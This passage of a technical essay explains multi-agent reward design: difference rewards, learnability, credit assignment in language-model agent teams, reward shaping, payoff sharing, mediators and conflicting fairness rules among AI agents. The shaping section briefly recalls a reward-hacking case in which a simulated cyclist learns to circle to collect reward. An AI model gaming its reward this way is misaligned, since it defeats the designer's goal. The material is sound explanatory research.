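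Where the agents end up depends on where they start. Agent 1 does better by yielding if it expects agent 2 to take the large job with probability above 2/7, and agent 2 does better with the large job if it expects agent 1 to yield with probability above 1/7. Agents that begin by choosing at random will therefore move towards the outcome with a total of 13. Agents that learned their habits under the old payoffs will start at (Keep, Small) and stay there, because neither gains by switching alone.

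### Alignment and the difference reward

A reward $R_i$ is *aligned* with $G$ if agent $i$ can raise it by changing its own action exactly when the change also raises $G$:

$$R_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge R_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \iff G(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge G(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system with this property "factored". They contrast it with the requirement that any change benefiting every agent must also raise $G$, which sounds just as sensible. That requirement always holds when $G$ is the sum of the agents' rewards, but the system can still settle at a very low $G$. In keep-or-yield with its original payoffs, for example, no change from (4, 1) benefits both agents, so the requirement doesn't rule out settling there.

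Alignment is stronger, but it only concerns changes by one agent at a time. If no agent randomises, an equilibrium of an aligned system is an outcome where no single agent can raise $G$ by changing its own action. This is a local maximum of $G$, like the total of 5 at (Keep, Small), and may be far below the highest value.

The team reward is aligned by definition. Another aligned reward is the *difference reward*, which is the global objective minus the value it would have had if the agent had taken a fixed default action $c_i$:

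$$D_i(a) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

*Claim.* The difference reward is aligned with $G$, whatever the default.

*Proof.* The second term of $D_i$ doesn't depend on $a_i$, so it cancels when agent $i$ switches from $a_i'$ to $a_i$ and the others keep their actions fixed. $D_i$ therefore changes by exactly $G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_i', a_{-i})$.

In keep-or-yield, let agent 1's default be Keep and agent 2's be Small. At (Yield, Large), agent 1 gets 13 − 3 = 10 and agent 2 gets 13 − 1 = 12.

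| | Agent 2: Small | Agent 2: Large |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: Keep** | (0, 0) | (0, −2) |
| **Agent 1: Yield** | (−4, 0) | (10, 12) |

The equilibria and the thresholds of 2/7 and 1/7 are the same as under the team reward. This follows from the proof, since each agent gains or loses exactly as much by switching as it would under the team reward, even when the others randomise. Changing the default can't help either, since it only adds a term that the agent doesn't control.

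The two rewards at (Yield, Large) add up to 22, although the total is 13. This would be a problem if the company paid the rewards in money, as it is for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, whose payoffs have the same structure. Tumer and Agogino (2002) note the resemblance in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*. For software agents, the rewards are only numbers used in training, so they don't have to add up to the total.

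### Learnability

If the difference reward has the same equilibria as the team reward, its advantage must lie elsewhere. It lies in how quickly an agent can find out which of its actions are good. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer measure this by an agent's *learnability*,

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{a_i} R_i \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{a_{-i}} R_i \rVert},$$

the sensitivity of its reward to its own action, divided by the sensitivity of its reward to everyone else's. Subtracting the default term leaves the numerator unchanged. It shrinks the denominator if the other agents' actions affect both terms in much the same way.

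Suppose 100 robots each choose between a useful action, which adds 1 to $G$, and a useless one, which adds nothing. While they choose at random, one robot's choice changes the team reward by 1, but the other 99 robots' choices cause the reward to vary with a standard deviation of about 5. The robot would need to try each action about 200 times before the difference between the averages reached two standard errors. If the useless action is the default, the robot's difference reward is 1 for the useful action and 0 for the useless one, so it needs to try each only once.

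With two agents there is little noise to remove. When agent 1 keeps the machine, its team reward is 5 or 3 depending on agent 2, while its difference reward is always 0. But when it yields, its difference reward varies by 14 and its team reward by 12.

### The El Farol bar and the rovers

The early experiments used a puzzle that the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994 and named after the El Farol bar. People want to go to the bar only if it won't be too crowded. In the version by Wolpert and colleagues, 168 learning agents each chose one of seven nights every week. With $x_k$ agents attending on night $k$, the global objective was

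$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{7} x_k\, e^{-x_k/6}.$$

A night is worth most, about 2.2, when six agents attend. There are too many agents for every night to have six, so the best arrangement puts six on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh, for a total value of about 13.2.

One natural reward splits each night's value equally among those who came. Every agent then looks for the emptiest night, so they spread out evenly, with 24 on each night, for a total of about 3.1. This outcome is Pareto-efficient within a single week, because any other pattern puts more than 24 agents on some night and leaves them worse off. (Over many weeks, taking turns on the good nights would help everyone.)

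An agent's difference reward is its night's value minus what that value would be without the agent. An agent that joins six others on a night gets about −0.03, while one on the crowded night gets almost exactly 0, so no agent on the crowded night gains by moving.

In typical runs after 2,000 weeks, $G$ was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with the equal split. The team reward eventually reached the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In a variant where only one night counted towards $G$, the team reward took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as the difference reward. The difference reward also needed less communication, because each agent had to know only the attendance on its own night.

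These agents were programs, so a bad evening did not harm them. If they were people, the designer would need a different $G$, because this arrangement gives 132 of the 168 a bad evening.

Tumer and Agogino studied a harder problem, in which agents had to learn sequences of moves. Simulated rovers collected tokens of varying value on a grid, and the first rover to reach a token removed it. With 40 rovers on a 20-by-20 grid, rovers rewarded for their own tokens did worse than rovers moving at random, because they all headed for the corner with the most valuable tokens. The team reward did slightly better but learning was slow, and it fell further behind with 100 rovers. Difference rewards came close to the best possible result.

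They also give a small case with the same structure as keep-or-yield. One rover stands next to a token worth 10, and a token worth 5 lies two squares away on its other side. A second rover can reach only the 10, and only if the first leaves it. Acting selfishly, the first rover takes the 10 and the second gets nothing. This equilibrium is Pareto-efficient, but its total is 10 when 15 is attainable. Under the difference reward, the first rover earns nothing for taking the 10, because the second would have collected it anyway, and earns 5 for taking the 5, so it leaves the 10 for the second rover.

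There is also a worse equilibrium here, though only a weak one. If the second rover leaves, the first does best to take the 10, and the second then gains nothing by coming back.

### Choosing and estimating the default

The choice of default affects learnability but not alignment. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer compared several defaults in the bar problem: being absent, attending every night, and an "average" action that counts as a seventh of a visit to each night. No agent can actually take the average action, but $G$ can still be computed for it. When each agent chose one night, the average action quickly led to the best arrangement, absence led to a fairly good one, and attending every night worked badly. The average action also clearly beat absence with Tumer and Agogino's 100 rovers.

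In theory, an even better baseline is the expected value of $G$ over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by how often it takes them. But a new reward changes how the agent behaves, which changes those frequencies and therefore the reward. Long sequences of moves also create too many possibilities to average over. Tumer and Agogino had to approximate this baseline crudely, and their approximation did worse than the fixed average action.

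Calculating any difference reward exactly requires a formula for $G$ and knowledge of what everyone did. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, had each agent estimate the reward instead. The agent uses broadcast values of $G$ to learn to predict $G$ from its own situation and action, then subtracts its prediction for the default action from the actual value. In tests with the bar problem and rovers, this reached up to 98% of the performance of the exact reward. The estimate can't fully separate out the effect of the other agents' actions on a given occasion, because the agent never sees them, but it becomes more accurate as their behavior becomes more consistent.

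### Credit in teams of language-model agents

The problem has come up again in teams of language-model agents, which exchange messages and produce one answer that a checker marks right or wrong. If every agent's reward is that mark, an agent that sends a useless message gets the same reward as one that sends the decisive message.

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models in which a "Thinker" wrote out its reasoning and a "Solver" gave the answer. The Thinker's reward was based on the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answered alone. The Solver needed a different reward because without the Solver there would be no answer to score.

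On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this method beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points across four base models, or 5 to 11 more correct answers. Other results were mixed. On a 40-question competition test, switching from the shared reward to this method raised one model's score from 25% to 35% but lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, the switch lowered one model's MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. The method also called the checker more often, so extra computation may explain part of its gains.

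Removing an agent is an awkward default for language models, because the other agents then receive input unlike any they normally get. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, prove that the removal shifts the credit for all of an agent's possible messages at a given point by the same amount. The shift doesn't change which message gets the most credit, just as a different default doesn't affect alignment. But its size varies from point to point, so it distorts comparisons between agents.

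Their alternative replaces a message instead of deleting it. If the written record contains everything that later agents read, the designer can rewind the team to any message, substitute another that the same agent might have written, and rerun the rest. A message's credit is the average final mark of runs that use it minus the average for runs that use the alternatives. Physical systems can rarely be rewound, so earlier researchers usually trained a second model, called a critic, to predict what would have happened.

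Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on a team of two agents. Their reference was a ranking of the alternative messages based on 16 reruns of each. The ranking from four reruns had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, close to the 0.73 between two 16-rerun rankings. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29. When they trained the team with the rerun credit, it scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than with the stronger of two rival methods.

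Chen and colleagues found that the noise in a message's credit depends on how many reruns that message gets and how much the final marks vary, not directly on the number of agents. But reruns take computing time, so with a fixed budget, a longer conversation leaves fewer reruns for each message. Eight reruns, for example, are too few to compare even two alternatives for each of five messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) likewise lists as the method's main limitation that the computation grows with the length of the record and the number of messages.

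Some researchers instead use the *Shapley value*, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the agents could join. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines it with a shared reward for accuracy and a reward for good use of tools. In *Shapley-Coop* (2025), self-interested language-model agents negotiate over who contributed what, then use the Shapley value to divide the proceeds of their work.

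In keep-or-yield, both agents start from their default actions. If agent 1 yields, the total changes by −4 when it moves first and by 10 when it moves second, for an average of 3. If agent 2 takes the large job, the total changes by −2 when it moves first and by 12 when it moves second, for an average of 5. These averages are the agents' credits, and they add up to 8, which is exactly the gain, whereas the difference rewards add up to 22.

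However, Shapley credit can reward an agent for actions that lower the total. Suppose the total at (Yield, Small) were −7 instead of 1. Agent 1's credit for yielding would then be the average of −12 and 10, which is −1. So agent 1 would keep the machine even when agent 2 took the large job, although yielding would raise the total by 10. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a gain after the work is done than to guiding an agent's choices.

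### Shaping rewards without moving the equilibria

Designers often add small intermediate rewards to help an agent learn a long task, but these can backfire. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, recall a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for every moment it stayed upright on a simulated bicycle, and it learned to ride in circles instead of to its destination.

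*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the system moves from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which the agent reduces the value of rewards one step later. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

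because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and nothing any agent does can change it. Every combination of strategies therefore keeps its old payoffs apart from a constant for each agent, so the Nash equilibria are the same. Without the zero at the end, an agent could profit by finishing in a state with a high potential. The cyclist gains nothing by circling, because it pays back each bonus when it leaves the state that earned it.

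Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents learn. For a single agent with a fixed potential, it has the same effect as starting with higher value estimates for states with high potential. Suppose the company in keep-or-yield gives each agent the team reward, and also gives agent 1 a bonus for handing over the machine, which the company takes back at the end of the day. If this makes agent 1 yield more than a seventh of the time early in training, agent 2 will find that the large job earns more reward on average, and the two may settle on the equilibrium with a team reward of 13. The old equilibrium still exists, and the agents have no incentive to leave it if they reach it first.

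Devlin and colleagues combined shaping with difference rewards in a beach version of the bar problem, where 100 agents spread themselves over five sections, each of which is best with seven people. Agents settled up to 23.8 times faster with the combination than with difference rewards alone. But the potential gave each agent a bonus for standing in the section it would occupy in the best arrangement, so the designer had to know that arrangement in advance. They also tried a potential that doesn't require this knowledge, the value of $G$ without the agent. Adding it to the team reward worked significantly better than the team reward alone, but less well than the hand-made potential.

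### Giving up alignment to escape a bad equilibrium

An aligned reward can't remove the equilibrium (Keep, Small), because no single agent can raise $G$ from there, but a misaligned reward sometimes can. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two agents cover targets, and each target counts once towards $G$ however many agents cover it. Suppose agent 1 can cover a target worth 1 or one worth 1.1, and agent 2 can cover the same 1.1 target or one worth 0.1.

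Under the team reward, if agent 1 moves first, it covers the 1.1, and agent 2 then covers the 0.1, for a total of 1.2. Neither gains by switching alone, since the total would drop to 1.1. The best total is 2.1, with agent 1 on the 1 and agent 2 on the 1.1.

Now suppose the designer also rewards a second agent that covers a target with half the target's value. Agent 2 joins agent 1, because this earns it 0.55 instead of the 0.1 from its own target. Agent 1 now counts as the second agent on the shared target, so it would earn only 0.55 by staying, and it leaves for the target worth 1. $G$ falls from 1.2 to 1.1 for the one step in which both agents cover the same target, then rises to 2.1.

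Konda and colleagues calculate what share of the best total such designs can guarantee when adding agents to a resource never lowers the total but brings diminishing returns. The *curvature* $C$ measures how far returns diminish. It is 0 if every agent adds as much as the first and 1 if later agents eventually add nothing. The table gives the guaranteed share, so larger numbers are better.

| | Team reward | Best designed reward | The same two at $C = 1$ |
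|---|---|---|---|
| **After the agents settle** | $1/(1+C)$ | $1 - C/e$ | 50% and 63% |
| **After each agent has chosen once** | $1/(1+C)$ | $1 - C/2$ | 50% and 50% |

At $C = 1$, the improvement lowers the price of anarchy from 2 to about 1.58. According to *Optimal Design of Best Response Dynamics in Resource Allocation Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2022), no fast algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction $1 - C/e$ of the optimal welfare, even if it controls all the agents centrally.

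The two rows need different rewards, and choosing the best reward for one can weaken the guarantee in the other. At $C = 1$, the reward with the best long-run guarantee provides no guarantee after one round. This matters for agents that have to act before they settle, which can take a very long time. The differences are smaller in typical cases. In 100 random problems with 20 agents defending 30 targets, the rewards performed similarly on average, and performance barely changed after the second round.

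These guarantees don't cover Keep-or-yield because its returns increase rather than diminish. Yielding alone lowers the total by 4 and taking the large job alone lowers it by 2, but doing both raises it by 8. The bad equilibrium can therefore fall below the 50% in the table, and it has only 5/13, or 38%, of the best total.

Another remedy is to let agents change their actions together. In *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) study agents that share an objective and can move in groups of up to $k$. In their covering problems with 20 agents, the welfare guarantee rises with $k$, and a designed reward raises it further, but the computation needed to find the best joint move grows exponentially with $k$. In keep-or-yield, groups of two are enough under the team reward, because moving together raises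 both agents' rewards from 5 to 13. With the original payoffs, communication would not help, because agent 1 would refuse to move.

### Giving agents a share in one another's payoffs

A designer can also use a partial team reward, in which each agent's reward is its own payoff plus $s$ times the other's. At $s = 0$ the agents are selfish, and at $s = 1$ each receives the total payoff.

In keep-or-yield, if agent 2 takes the large job, agent 1 gets $1 + 12s$ by yielding and 3 by keeping the machine. (Yield, Large) therefore becomes an equilibrium at $s = 1/6$. Only agent 1 has to put weight on the other's payoff, since agent 2 does better with the large job anyway once the machine is free. The exchange of one seventh of all rewards in the discussion of contracts gives the same threshold, because an agent that keeps six sevenths of its own payoff and receives one seventh of the other's weighs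 the other's payoff one sixth as much as its own.

(Keep, Small) remains an equilibrium at every $s$. If agent 2 takes the small job, agent 1 would lose its payoff of 4 by yielding, and agent 2 would gain nothing. If agent 1 keeps the machine, agent 2's switching to the large job would make both agents worse off. Sharing the payoffs, equally or unequally, cannot make a move attractive if it helps neither agent.

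In their work on minimal reward transfer, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) count a social dilemma as resolved only when cooperating is best for each agent whatever the others do. It isn't enough for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, because agents might still have to guess which equilibrium the others will play. The *self-interest level* is the largest share of its own reward that every agent can keep with cooperation still best whatever the others do. It is 3/4 in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting brings the defector 1.

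With more players, the answer depends on who receives the transfers. Suppose $n$ agents stand in a ring, and cooperating gives 3 to one neighbour instead of 1 to oneself. If each agent keeps a share $k$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among all the others, a cooperator gets back only $3(1-k)/(n-1)$ from the neighbour it helped. This must be at least the $k$ it gives up, so

$$k \le \frac{3}{n+2}.$$

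Ten agents can then keep only a quarter of their rewards. But if each agent transfers reward only to the neighbour whose choice affects it, each can keep three quarters, however long the ring is. Willis and colleagues find the best pattern of transfers for any such game with a linear program, which needs up to $n2^{n-1}$ constraints, or 5,120 for ten agents, to ensure that no agent gains by defecting.

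Equal sharing also fails when the best outcome requires similar agents to act differently. In one three-player game, total welfare is highest when exactly two players cooperate. Equal sharing can make all three outcomes with a single defector equilibria, but it doesn't determine which player should defect. Unequal transfers can do so if the players first agree on the roles, but each player may then have to give up as much as 8/11 of its reward.

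Willis and colleagues object that rewards for helping others are often simply added, not transferred from another agent. A designer can write such rewards into its own agents, but an independent agent may have no reason to accept them. Agents can also be reluctant to exchange existing rewards. In Chicken, for example, a driver who expects the other to swerve gains nothing by offering to share rewards.

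Other researchers let the agents learn what to share. Willis and colleagues describe several such attempts:

- **Prosocial rewards**, which add a term for the group's average reward, helped learning agents reach the better equilibrium in Stag Hunt, a game where cooperation pays only if both players choose it.
- **Gifting** gives agents an extra action that hands some of their reward to another agent. Researchers have tried it in shared-resource games and in games of coordination.
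- **Learned incentives** go further. An agent works out how its payments will change what the others learn, and sets them to raise its own reward.
- **Loss-sharing** has the agents learn a whole table of transfers that lowers the price of anarchy. In longer games, it fell short of the welfare that fully cooperative agents achieved.

In keep-or-yield, if agent 2 learned incentives well, it could discover the payment for yielding from the contracts section. It would still need a way to pay agent 1, and agent 1 would have to yield often enough during training for agent 2 to notice the benefit.

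More concern for others can raise the price of anarchy. In the earlier example of two drivers using each other's roads, a driver who switches back to the near road saves 9 minutes but delays the other by 10. A selfish driver therefore switches, while a driver who values the other's time more than 0.9 times as much as their own does not. The price of anarchy on these roads is 1 for selfish drivers and 2.9 for altruistic ones.

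Altruistic drivers who fully care about the delay they cause act as if they were paying a marginal-cost toll for it, so the worst case that Paccagnan and colleagues found for those tolls also applies to them. The team reward and the difference reward give drivers these same incentives, so they have the same worst case.

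## Repetition, mediators and agreed rules for choosing outcomes

Sometimes nobody can change the payoffs, because the agents have nothing to pay each other with and work for different owners, so no single designer can rewrite their rewards. They can still base their choices on what the others did in earlier rounds, hand their decisions to a mediator they all trust, or agree on a rule for choosing between outcomes. These methods work well when some outcome is better for everyone than the current one, but they do much less for a group already at an efficient outcome with low total welfare.

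### Repeated play

Suppose two agents play the earlier prisoner's dilemma many times, and after each round another follows with probability $\delta$. Both cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on both defect. An agent that always cooperates expects 2 per round. An agent that defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if } \delta \ge \tfrac12.$$

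The threat is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of each single round. But it sustains cooperation only if the agents don't know which round is the last. If they knew, they would both defect in that round, so they would have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

The *folk theorem* generalises this. An agent can *secure* a payoff if it can get at least that much on average whatever the other does. Suppose some lottery over the outcomes would give each of two agents a higher average payoff than it can secure. If $\delta$ is close enough to 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives them those same average payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma each agent can secure 1, so repetition can sustain (2, 2) but doesn't guarantee it, because it can also sustain (1.1, 1.1).

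### Reputation

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can still cooperate if they can look up one another's records. Under a norm that Robert Sugden described in 1986, agents cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. Each agent starts in good standing and loses it if it fails to cooperate with a partner in good standing.

To follow this norm, an agent has to know whether its partner defected last week and, if so, against whom, because defecting against a known defector is part of the norm. Tewolde and colleagues show that records of a partner's own past rounds are enough for cooperation to be a Nash equilibrium. But with only these records, the proof relies on threats that agents might not want to carry out, since an agent that punishes a defector can look like a defector to its next partner.

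### Recommendations and mediators

A trusted third party can help even if the agents meet only once. The weaker way to help is to give advice, by drawing an outcome from a lottery that everyone knows and telling each agent only its own action in that outcome. If every agent does best by following its advice when the others follow theirs, the lottery is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

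In the earlier game of Chicken, each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose the adviser tells both to swerve with probability 1/2, only the first with probability 1/4, and only the second with probability 1/4. A driver told to swerve infers that the other was also told to swerve with probability 2/3. If the other obeys, swerving gives an expected payoff of $\tfrac23 \cdot 6 + \tfrac13 \cdot 2 = 14/3$ and going straight gives $\tfrac23 \cdot 7 = 14/3$, so the driver gains nothing by disobeying. A driver told to go straight knows that the other was told to swerve, so obeying is better. The expected total is 10.5, compared with 9 at either equilibrium without randomness and 12 if both always swerved. No correlated equilibrium has a higher expected total, because advising both to swerve more often would give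 a driver told to swerve a reason to go straight.

An agent will not follow advice to choose a strictly dominated action. Agent 1 in keep-or-yield would ignore any recommendation to yield, just as both agents in a prisoner's dilemma would ignore advice to cooperate.

A *mediator* can do more, because it acts for the agents that delegate to it. Its plan is public, and agents remain free to act for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Agent 1's payoffs are then:

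| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 delegates | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than acting alone, and it is strictly better if the other agent delegates. Mutual cooperation therefore becomes an equilibrium without payments or future meetings. But if agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues suggest traffic as an application, where a navigation service would route all the drivers who hand over control.

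### One theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues bring these mechanisms together with contracts in one result.

*Theorem.* Let $s^*$ be a Nash equilibrium of a game, and let $a$ be a choice of actions with $u_i(a) > u_i(s^*)$ for every agent $i$. Then mediation and contracts each have a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs $u(a)$. So do repetition and reputation with full records, if $\delta$ is high enough.

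In all four proofs, the agents play $a$ and fall back on $s^*$ if anyone departs from the plan. With mediation and contracts, they first propose arrangements and vote on them, and they play $s^*$ if the right one doesn't win.

The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. In the social dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues study, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect throughout and reject any contract. The theorem also requires every agent to gain, so it doesn't apply to keep-or-yield, where agent 1 already gets its highest payoff.

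### The ceiling in keep-or-yield

The folk theorem is more permissive because it compares payoffs with what agents can secure, rather than with what they get at an equilibrium. In keep-or-yield, agent 1 can secure only 3, since agent 2 can take the large job even when the machine isn't available. Agent 2 can secure 1 with the small job.

This allows a higher total, but only up to a point. Write $W$ for total welfare. At each of the four outcomes,

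$$8u_1 + 3W \le 47.$$

At (4, 1) the left side is 32 + 15 = 47, and at (1, 12) it is 8 + 39 = 47. At the other two outcomes it is 33 and 3. An inequality of this kind that holds at every outcome also holds for averages, so it covers lotteries and repeated play. Agent 1 can keep the machine every day, so its average is at least 3. Then $3W \le 47 - 24 = 23$, and

$$W \le \tfrac{23}{3} \approx 7.7.$$

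To reach that ceiling, agent 1 would have to yield one day in three, which would give it an average of exactly 3 and agent 2 an average of 14/3. Agent 1 would then lose nothing by refusing. Yielding one day in four gives (3.25, 3.75), for a total of 7, and patient agents can sustain this arrangement. If agent 1 keeps the machine on a day when it should yield, it gains 2. Agent 2 then takes the large job for the next twelve days, which limits agent 1 to 3 a day, an average loss of 0.25 a day, or 3 in all. Agent 2 also loses by punishing, since it earns 0 a day instead of 1. But if the agents revert permanently to (4, 1) whenever agent 2 fails to punish, agent 2 does better by punishing.

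Agent 1 ends up with less than the 4 it started with and goes along only because of the threat. This looks more like extortion than cooperation, even though the total rises. The folk theorem also supports average payoffs just above (3, 1), which total about 4, so repeated play can leave the agents with a lower total than the 5 they get in a single round.

A mediator can produce the same payoffs in one day. If both agents delegate, the mediator picks (Yield, Large) with probability 1/4 and (Keep, Small) otherwise. If only agent 2 delegates, the mediator takes the large job for agent 2, and if only agent 1 delegates, it keeps the machine for agent 1. It is then an equilibrium for both agents to delegate, but agent 1 would vote against appointing this mediator. If agent 1 can veto the arrangement, the total stays at 5.

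### Choosing among efficient outcomes

Coordination helps more when the best outcome is already stable. In the earlier choice between two technical standards, A yields (9, 2), B yields (3, 4), and a mismatch yields nothing, so the agents only need a way to choose between A and B.

In a symmetric game, such as one with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the agents can take turns or toss a coin that both can see. Thomas Schelling called such solutions *focal points*, because people expect each other to think of them. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) adds that every impartial measure of welfare leads to the same solution here. A measure is impartial if it gives the same answer when the agents swap places.

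The choice between A and B is not symmetric, so reasonable rules disagree about it. If the agents can mix the two standards over time, four well-known rules give these results:

| Rule | Share of days on A | Average payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | All | (9, 2) | 11 |
| Highest product (Nash) | 3/4 | (7.5, 2.5) | 10 |
| Equal fractions of each agent's best payoff (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 4/7 | (6.4, 2.9) | 9.3 |
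| Highest minimum | 1/8 | (3.75, 3.75) | 7.5 |

All four results are efficient. Adopting any of these rules in advance prevents mismatches, but only the first guarantees the highest total welfare.

Some lopsided games are easier. Stastny and colleagues describe one with two equilibria, with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second is efficient, but no impartial rule would choose it, because it has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality than the first.

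People who jointly own a machine can also write the rule into the machine. The simplest design maximises a weighted sum of the owners' payoffs, so they only have to bargain over the weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that fixed weights are inefficient if the owners hold different beliefs. Suppose a machine will earn 1 tomorrow, and one owner thinks the chance of sun is 90% while the other thinks it is 10%. An equal split gives each owner 0.5. If the first owner takes everything when it is sunny and the second takes everything when it isn't, each expects 0.9, so both prefer this. An efficient machine must therefore multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the machine later observes. In the example, equal weights become 9 to 1 in the first owner's favour if it is sunny.

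The bet is efficient judged by the owners' own beliefs. But the machine pays out 1 whatever the weather, while the owners' expected payoffs add up to 1.8, so their expectations cannot both be right. The bet does nothing for a designer who wants to maximize the total actually paid.

### Agreeing before anyone knows their role

The two agents in keep-or-yield might agree on a rule before they know which of them will control the machine. If each is equally likely to be agent 1, each expects 2.5 from (Keep, Small) and 6.5 from (Yield, Large), so both would choose the rule with the highest total. John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s to argue for judging societies by the sum of utilities.

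The agreement still needs enforcing, because whoever turns out to control the machine would gain 2 by keeping it. Repetition can do this if the roles keep changing. Suppose a coin toss decides each morning who controls the machine, and the agents go back to (Keep, Small) for good once somebody breaks the agreement. Breaking it gains 2 today and loses 4 on each later day, on average. Keeping to it is best if

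$$2 \le \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if } \delta \ge \tfrac13.$$

The agents then reach a total of 13 without any payments. The ceiling of 23/3 doesn't apply, because no agent always has the losing role. This remedy is easy to use where roles rotate, but it doesn't help a machine's owner who expects to keep owning it.

### Agents built to different standards of fairness

A rule for choosing outcomes helps only if the agents agree on it. Companies that build negotiating agents separately may give them different ideas of a fair outcome. If agent 1 insists on the highest total payoff and agent 2 on the highest minimum payoff, agent 1 uses standard A every day and agent 2 uses it one day in eight. They match only on that day, so their total payoff averages about 1.4. If both had used the same rule, it would have averaged at least 7.5.

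Stastny and colleagues tested this by training reinforcement learning agents separately and then pairing them. The agents usually cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, where only one outcome counts as cooperation. In two games with several efficient outcomes and unequal payoffs, performance dropped slightly when the partners had learned the same measure of welfare and sharply when they had learned different ones. In the second of these games, an agent sometimes mistook its partner's different standard of fairness for defection and punished the partner.

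Their remedy is to give each agent a set of acceptable rules. If the partner seems to be following another rule from the set, the agent picks a new rule from the set at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the rules in the set. With this remedy, coordination in the simpler of the two games failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common.

But flexibility can be exploited. If agent 1 accepts either rule and agent 2 accepts only the highest minimum, they end up at (3.75, 3.75), which suits agent 2. If agent 2 accepts either rule and agent 1 accepts only the other rule, they end up at (9, 2). Each agent would rather insist while the other is flexible, but both do badly if both insist, so choosing how flexible to be is itself a game of Chicken.

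The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, which builds on a 2019 research agenda by Jesse Clifton, concludes from this regress that greater intelligence might not solve the problem. Any method of settling the disagreement will favour one side, so the agents have to bargain over the method too. An agent may also have good reason to reject an unfair offer even when refusing harms it, because a reputation for accepting anything invites worse offers. Different beliefs can cause the same kind of failure. If one agent has committed itself to a threat and the other thinks it is bluffing, the first will carry out the threat, although both would have preferred to avoid this.

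Some evidence suggests that people's standards differ in this way. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing, Western students usually offer an average of 42% to 48% of the sum. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture, but the Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as weak evidence because distrust of strangers would have the same effect.

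One reply is that capable agents may reason together about what makes a rule fair and settle on one both can accept. That seems plausible for many agents, but their training doesn't guarantee it. More practically, developers can coordinate before they deploy their agents, either by making the agents' bargaining methods compatible or by building one system together. At that stage developers know little about which rule will favour them, so they are in nearly the same position as agents that don't yet know their roles. They also have a strong shared interest in avoiding conflict. Agreement gets harder the longer they wait, because it becomes clearer who would gain from each rule.

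### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that cannot agree on a rule may still agree to make their disagreements less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed *safe Pareto improvements*, in which agents commit to change how they play so that nobody ends up worse off than under the original way of playing, whatever the outcome of that would have been. Suppose two countries are about to go to war over land worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning, and the war would do 30 worth of damage to each, so each expects 20. If they draw lots with the same odds instead, each expects 50, and neither has to concede anything about who deserves the land.

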